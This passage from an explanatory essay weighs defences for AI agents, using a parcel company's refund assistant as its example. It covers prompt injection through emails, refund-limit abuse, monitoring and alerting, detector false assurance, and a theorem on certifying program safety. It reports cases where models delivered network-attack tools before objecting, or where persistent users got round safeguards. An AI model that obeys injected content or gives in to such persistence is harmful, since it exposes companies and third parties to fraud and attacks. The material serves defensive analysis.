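| 2 | Look up a delivery | The sender's parcel | Allowed |
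| 3 | Look up a delivery | Another customer's parcel | Refused |
| 4 | Send a message | An outside address | Held for approval |

Summarising a complaint doesn't require the last two steps, so an analyst would have a good reason to read the email. OWASP recommends alerts when an agent takes a sensitive action after retrieving outside content, and when the software often refuses an agent's requests. It also recommends cumulative limits. The parcel company's €50 limit on each refund wouldn't stop an agent from paying the same person 30 refunds of €50, or €1,500 in total.

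These measures can miss problems too. If a customer lies about a missing parcel and gets a €40 refund, the action log shows an ordinary refund within the limit. Checking an agent's actions in advance is also difficult when the agent writes its own programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Watching the program run will eventually reveal any violation, but no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program.

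Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. His proof concerns the gatekeeper's actual question, which makes it more relevant to agents than Vassilev's, but it is still a worst-case result. He gives no probability of harm, and such cases weren't typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. A time limit makes the question answerable, although in the worst case the checker has to run the program for almost that long. A company can often avoid the problem by limiting the agent to a short list of approved actions.

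### Do detectors give false assurance?

Ball and colleagues intend their theorem as a warning against overconfidence in filters that check inputs. Talos's researchers write that safeguards accomplished little when they did engage. In one case, a man was building tools to overload other people's networks, and the model's replies included objections only after it had delivered the basic software.

This is good evidence that safeguards fail, but neither the theorem nor Talos's logs can show whether detectors create false assurance. That would require finding out whether companies that install a detector then take risks they would otherwise have avoided, such as connecting an assistant to more customer data.

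One argument for imperfect detectors is that they still make attacks slower and more visible. David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls rests on this idea, though he offers no measurements. The study of monitoring across conversations measured something similar, and its monitor caught more campaigns and caught them sooner. Even a detector that flags only 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten, if the attempts are independent. It would let most attempts through but would still be a decent alarm, provided that somebody reads the alerts. The calculation doesn't hold for attempts that resemble each other, or for a false claim of permission that the detector would never flag.

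Talos's cases offer some support for the argument about attackers' effort. The man with the network tools had to argue with the model whenever he wanted a change. Another user spent a long time trying to get a model to attack an app, then switched to one without safeguards, which did it quickly. For the developer of a general model, this suggests that refusals may only send attackers to other models. The parcel company is in a better position, because a thief who wants its refunds can't get them from another company's assistant.

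OpenAI takes a position between the two sides. It has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but it is optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly can reduce the risk substantially over time (quoted in The Decoder). Its optimism deserves more scrutiny than its admission because it sells agents.

On this evidence, a detector is useful for raising alarms and hindering casual attackers, but it is a poor reason to give an assistant more permissions. An auditor can look for false assurance by checking whether the company expanded the assistant's permissions after installing the detector. Suppose the detector stops 80% of the refund attacks that used to succeed, and the company responds by raising the refund limit from €50 to €500. One-fifth as many attacks now succeed, but each can cost ten times as much, so the most the company could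 lose has doubled.
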